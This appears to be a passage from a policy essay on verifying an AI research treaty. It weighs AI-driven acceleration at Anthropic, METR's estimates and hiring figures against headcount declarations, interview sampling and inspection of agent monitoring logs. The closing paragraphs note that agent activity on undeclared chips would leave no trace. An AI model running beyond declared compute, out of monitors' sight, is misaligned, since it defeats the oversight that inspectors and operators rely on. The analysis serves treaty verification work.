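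Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal messages and documents. A company that sells AI has an interest in showing that its product is highly capable, although admitting that AI is speeding up its research could also invite regulation.

Later evidence is mixed. An Anthropic report in October found that its agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so comparing hours makes them look more independent than they are. The company had also tripled in size in a year and was still hiring more technical staff, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. AI had therefore not yet reduced the size of Anthropic's workforce, but it had changed whom the company hired.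 The clearest change was in seniority, with junior employees falling from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff since early 2025.

METR's assessment, published in November, is the best outside evidence, even with the redactions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

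Anthropic's prospectus gives an even larger figure: in the three months to the end of September, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But it does not define a contribution, and a company can write far more code without making many more discoveries.

A headcount is already a poor measure of how much research a laboratory can do, though this is the author's own inference, as neither Anthropic nor METR discusses the implications for a treaty. If AI doubled the output of the invented laboratory's 120 researchers, the state could move half of them to a secret site and the laboratory could keep up its old pace. The declared total would fall to 60, which might look as if the state was winding down its research. No agreed factor exists for correcting the total, since the available estimates run from 1.3 to 45 and measure different things.

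A list of names would keep more of its value for now, because people still direct the work and can therefore be witnesses. But a banned project might need fewer people. If AI let 25 people do the work of the original 50 in the sampling example, the chance that 200 interviews would expose the project would fall from 33 to 18 per cent, with d at 0.2. With only five people, it would be 4 per cent.

One of Anthropic's scenarios goes much further, to companies where 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This has not happened, and McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If it did happen, a country's entire frontier workforce could fit in one building, and a headcount would be almost no guide to what that workforce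 could do.

States could then declare the work that AI agents were doing, as well as the chips those agents ran on. Article VII of the MIRI draft already lists declarations of chip workloads among its possible methods. However, Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. They were less worried about this in 2025 because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance the field much. METR's findings make that assumption harder to defend.

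Agents leave better records than people. Anthropic says that every action its agents take passes through a monitoring system, which analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Inspectors could sample such records as they would sample researchers for interviews, and could re-examine a record without giving anyone time to rehearse. But the company would hold the records, which could contain the same secrets that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Inspectors would also find no trace of agents running on undeclared chips, just as they could not interview researchers the state had left off its list.
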